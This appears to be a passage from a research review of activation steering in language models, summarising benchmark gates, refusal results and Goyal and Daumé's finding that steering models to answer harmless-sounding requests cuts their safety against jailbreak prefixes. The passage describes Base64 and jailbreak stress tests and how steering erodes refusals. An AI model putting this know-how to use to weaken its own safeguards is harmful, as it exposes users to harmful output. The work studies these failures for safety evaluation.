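In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (March 2026), Ding, Hu and colleagues use separate calibration data to fix one steering strength per method and model, then keep it for every later test, because an engineer is unlikely to adjust the strength for every prompt in a deployed product. They compare four ways of making a vector, including difference-in-means, principal component analysis (PCA) of the activation differences, and ITI, which takes its vector from a classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations. None of the four tries to limit side effects.

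A method has to pass three gates:

1. The model gives the target answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of at least 0.70, which must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy on the target must also rise by 0.05, and the effect must not vary much between questions.
2. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU, falls by no more than 2 percentage points.
3. The steered model keeps at least 80% of its probability for the target answer under the worst of several disturbances, such as an added role description or a question written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

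Ding and colleagues report full results for refusal, where they tested difference-in-means and ITI on four models. On every model, both methods failed the first gate and only difference-in-means passed the second.

They chose each strength to maximise the target effect, which normally makes capability scores hard to compare. For refusal, however, the two methods reached almost the same target effect on three of the models. Each cell below gives the probability of the refusing answer, then the average accuracy on the four benchmarks.

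| Model | Unsteered | Difference-in-means | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.65 / 49.5% | 0.77 / 51.0% | 0.77 / 38.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67 / 52.0% | 0.75 / 51.5% | 0.75 / 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 75.8% | 0.66 / 74.0% | 0.65 / 68.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 / 59.5% | 0.58 / 59.8% | 0.64 / 54.3% |

On both Llama models, the two vectors raised refusal by the same amount, but ITI's lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 13 points more. This shows that the simplest method can be close to harmless when the target effect is small and the tests are multiple-choice. The linear probe in SteerScope, which used the same kind of vector as ITI, also did poorly. PCA did worst. On the 7B Llama model, it lowered reading comprehension by 20 points and MMLU by 14, averaged over eight behaviours, and it moved refusal slightly in the wrong direction.

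The third gate is less informative. When the questions were encoded in Base64, the probability of the target answer fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, which is what guessing between two options would give. Ding and colleagues interpret this as brittle steering, but they do not report how the unsteered models did on the encoded questions, which the models may have been unable to read. Weak methods can also pass this gate more easily. The only combination to pass was difference-in-means on Gemma-7B, where the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of a score that was barely above chance. The same method failed on Llama-2-7B, where the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51.

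All 15 hallucination figures for Llama-2-7B-chat match the corrigibility figures for the same model, so the paper probably repeats one set by mistake.

### Overlap with capability directions

Ding and colleagues also looked for a reason why ITI's refusal vector lost so much accuracy on Llama-2-7B when the difference-in-means vector lost none. They measured how far each vector overlaps with a direction that matters for answering questions:

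overlap = |cos(v, g)|

Here g is a gradient averaged over all the questions. For each question, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would most raise the score of the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one.

ITI's vector had an overlap of 0.086 and the difference-in-means vector 0.078. Ding and colleagues say this fits ITI's vector being more entangled with general ability. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is very small beside a gap of nearly 13 points in accuracy. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.01. Both values are several times that, so both vectors are probably somewhat entangled with general ability.

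Two features of the formula could explain why it separates them so poorly. The cosine ignores length, and a longer vector in the same direction does more damage. The absolute value discards the sign, so a vector that helps the model choose the right answer gets the same score as one that hinders it. Another of their cases also counts against the explanation, because ITI's vector on Llama-2-13B had an overlap of only 0.020, yet accuracy fell by 6 points. SKOP's experiments give better support to the idea that damage comes from shared directions. In them, Luo and colleagues split a vector into parts and steered with each part separately.

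### Efficacy and specificity

General benchmarks can miss damage to behaviours that are close to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate efficacy, meaning whether steering changes the target, from specificity, meaning whether it leaves everything else alone. They divide specificity into three parts:

- general specificity, which covers fluency and unrelated abilities
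- control specificity, which covers behaviours related to the target that should stay the same
- robust specificity, which asks whether those related behaviours also hold under unusual inputs such as jailbreaks

A check of 12 earlier papers on steering found that most had tested only fluency or benchmark accuracy, two had tested a related behaviour, and none had tested whether it held up under attack.

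Their experiment steers four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour is refusing requests that really are harmful. They compared five methods, each with 256 training examples, and chose the steering strength that best balanced the two behaviours on validation data. To test robustness, they put 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests.

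One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, tries to limit damage by projection. It is the approach behind the Surgical baseline in AlphaSteer's tests. It makes a false-refusal vector from harmless requests that sound dangerous and a true-refusal vector from harmful requests, subtracting the average for ordinary requests in both cases. It then projects some or all of the true-refusal vector out of the false-refusal vector and removes the resulting direction from the activations. To make the comparison fairer, Goyal and Daumé gave the other four methods examples of refusals to harmful requests as behaviour to preserve.

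The table gives results for difference-in-means first and partial orthogonalisation second. All figures are changes in percentage points from the unsteered model. The two harmless-request columns use different benchmarks, PHTest and the harder OR-Bench. Safety is the share of answers that a classifier labelled not harmful.

| Model | Answers, PHTest | Answers, OR-Bench | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
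|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8 / +9 | +15 / +57 | −4 / −3 | −28 / −25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 / +7 | +34 / +35 | −2 / +5 | −16 / −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +32 / +28 | +31 / +28 | −8 / +1 | −15 / −9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +18 / +9 | +19 / +20 | +4 / +4 | −16 / −10 |

Steering worked, and it reduced safety only slightly on ordinary harmful requests. On jailbreaks, it reduced safety for every model and every method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-in-means vector cut the share of safe answers to jailbreaks from 55% to 27%. Someone who tested only efficacy, exam accuracy and ordinary harmful requests would have judged that vector acceptable.

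Projection lost 3 to 6 points less safety under jailbreaks on all four models. The target effects were close to equal on OR-Bench, except on Llama-3.1-8B, where projection had a much larger effect and still lost slightly less safety. On PHTest, projection had a smaller effect on three of the four models, so weaker steering may explain some of the smaller loss there. Most of the safety loss remained with projection. Adding refusals to the training examples helped even less. The difference-in-means vector lost 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B with or without them, and on Llama-3.2-3B it lost 15 points with them and 9 without.

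To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation. Harmful requests preceded by jailbreak text lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that pushes harmless requests towards an answer would push the disguised harmful ones the same way. This is a concern for any method that needs to tell the two apart, including AlphaSteer and CAST. However, the plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, and AlphaSteer blocked most of the jailbreaks in its developers' tests, so the other dimensions probably hold some of the difference.

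The tests of general ability were fairly insensitive. Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering mostly preserved general ability, because only one drop was statistically significant, a 29-point fall in Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy under a vector trained directly on example answers. But the difference-in-means vector also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 7 points, which was not statistically significant but exceeds even the loosest limit in *How Far Can You Steer?*, 5 points.

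The study covers one behaviour and has no prompting baseline. A prompt telling the model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous might also weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. SteerScope does not settle whether it would, because it measures compliance with harmful requests that have no jailbreak text before them, and it steers mostly towards concepts unrelated to refusal.
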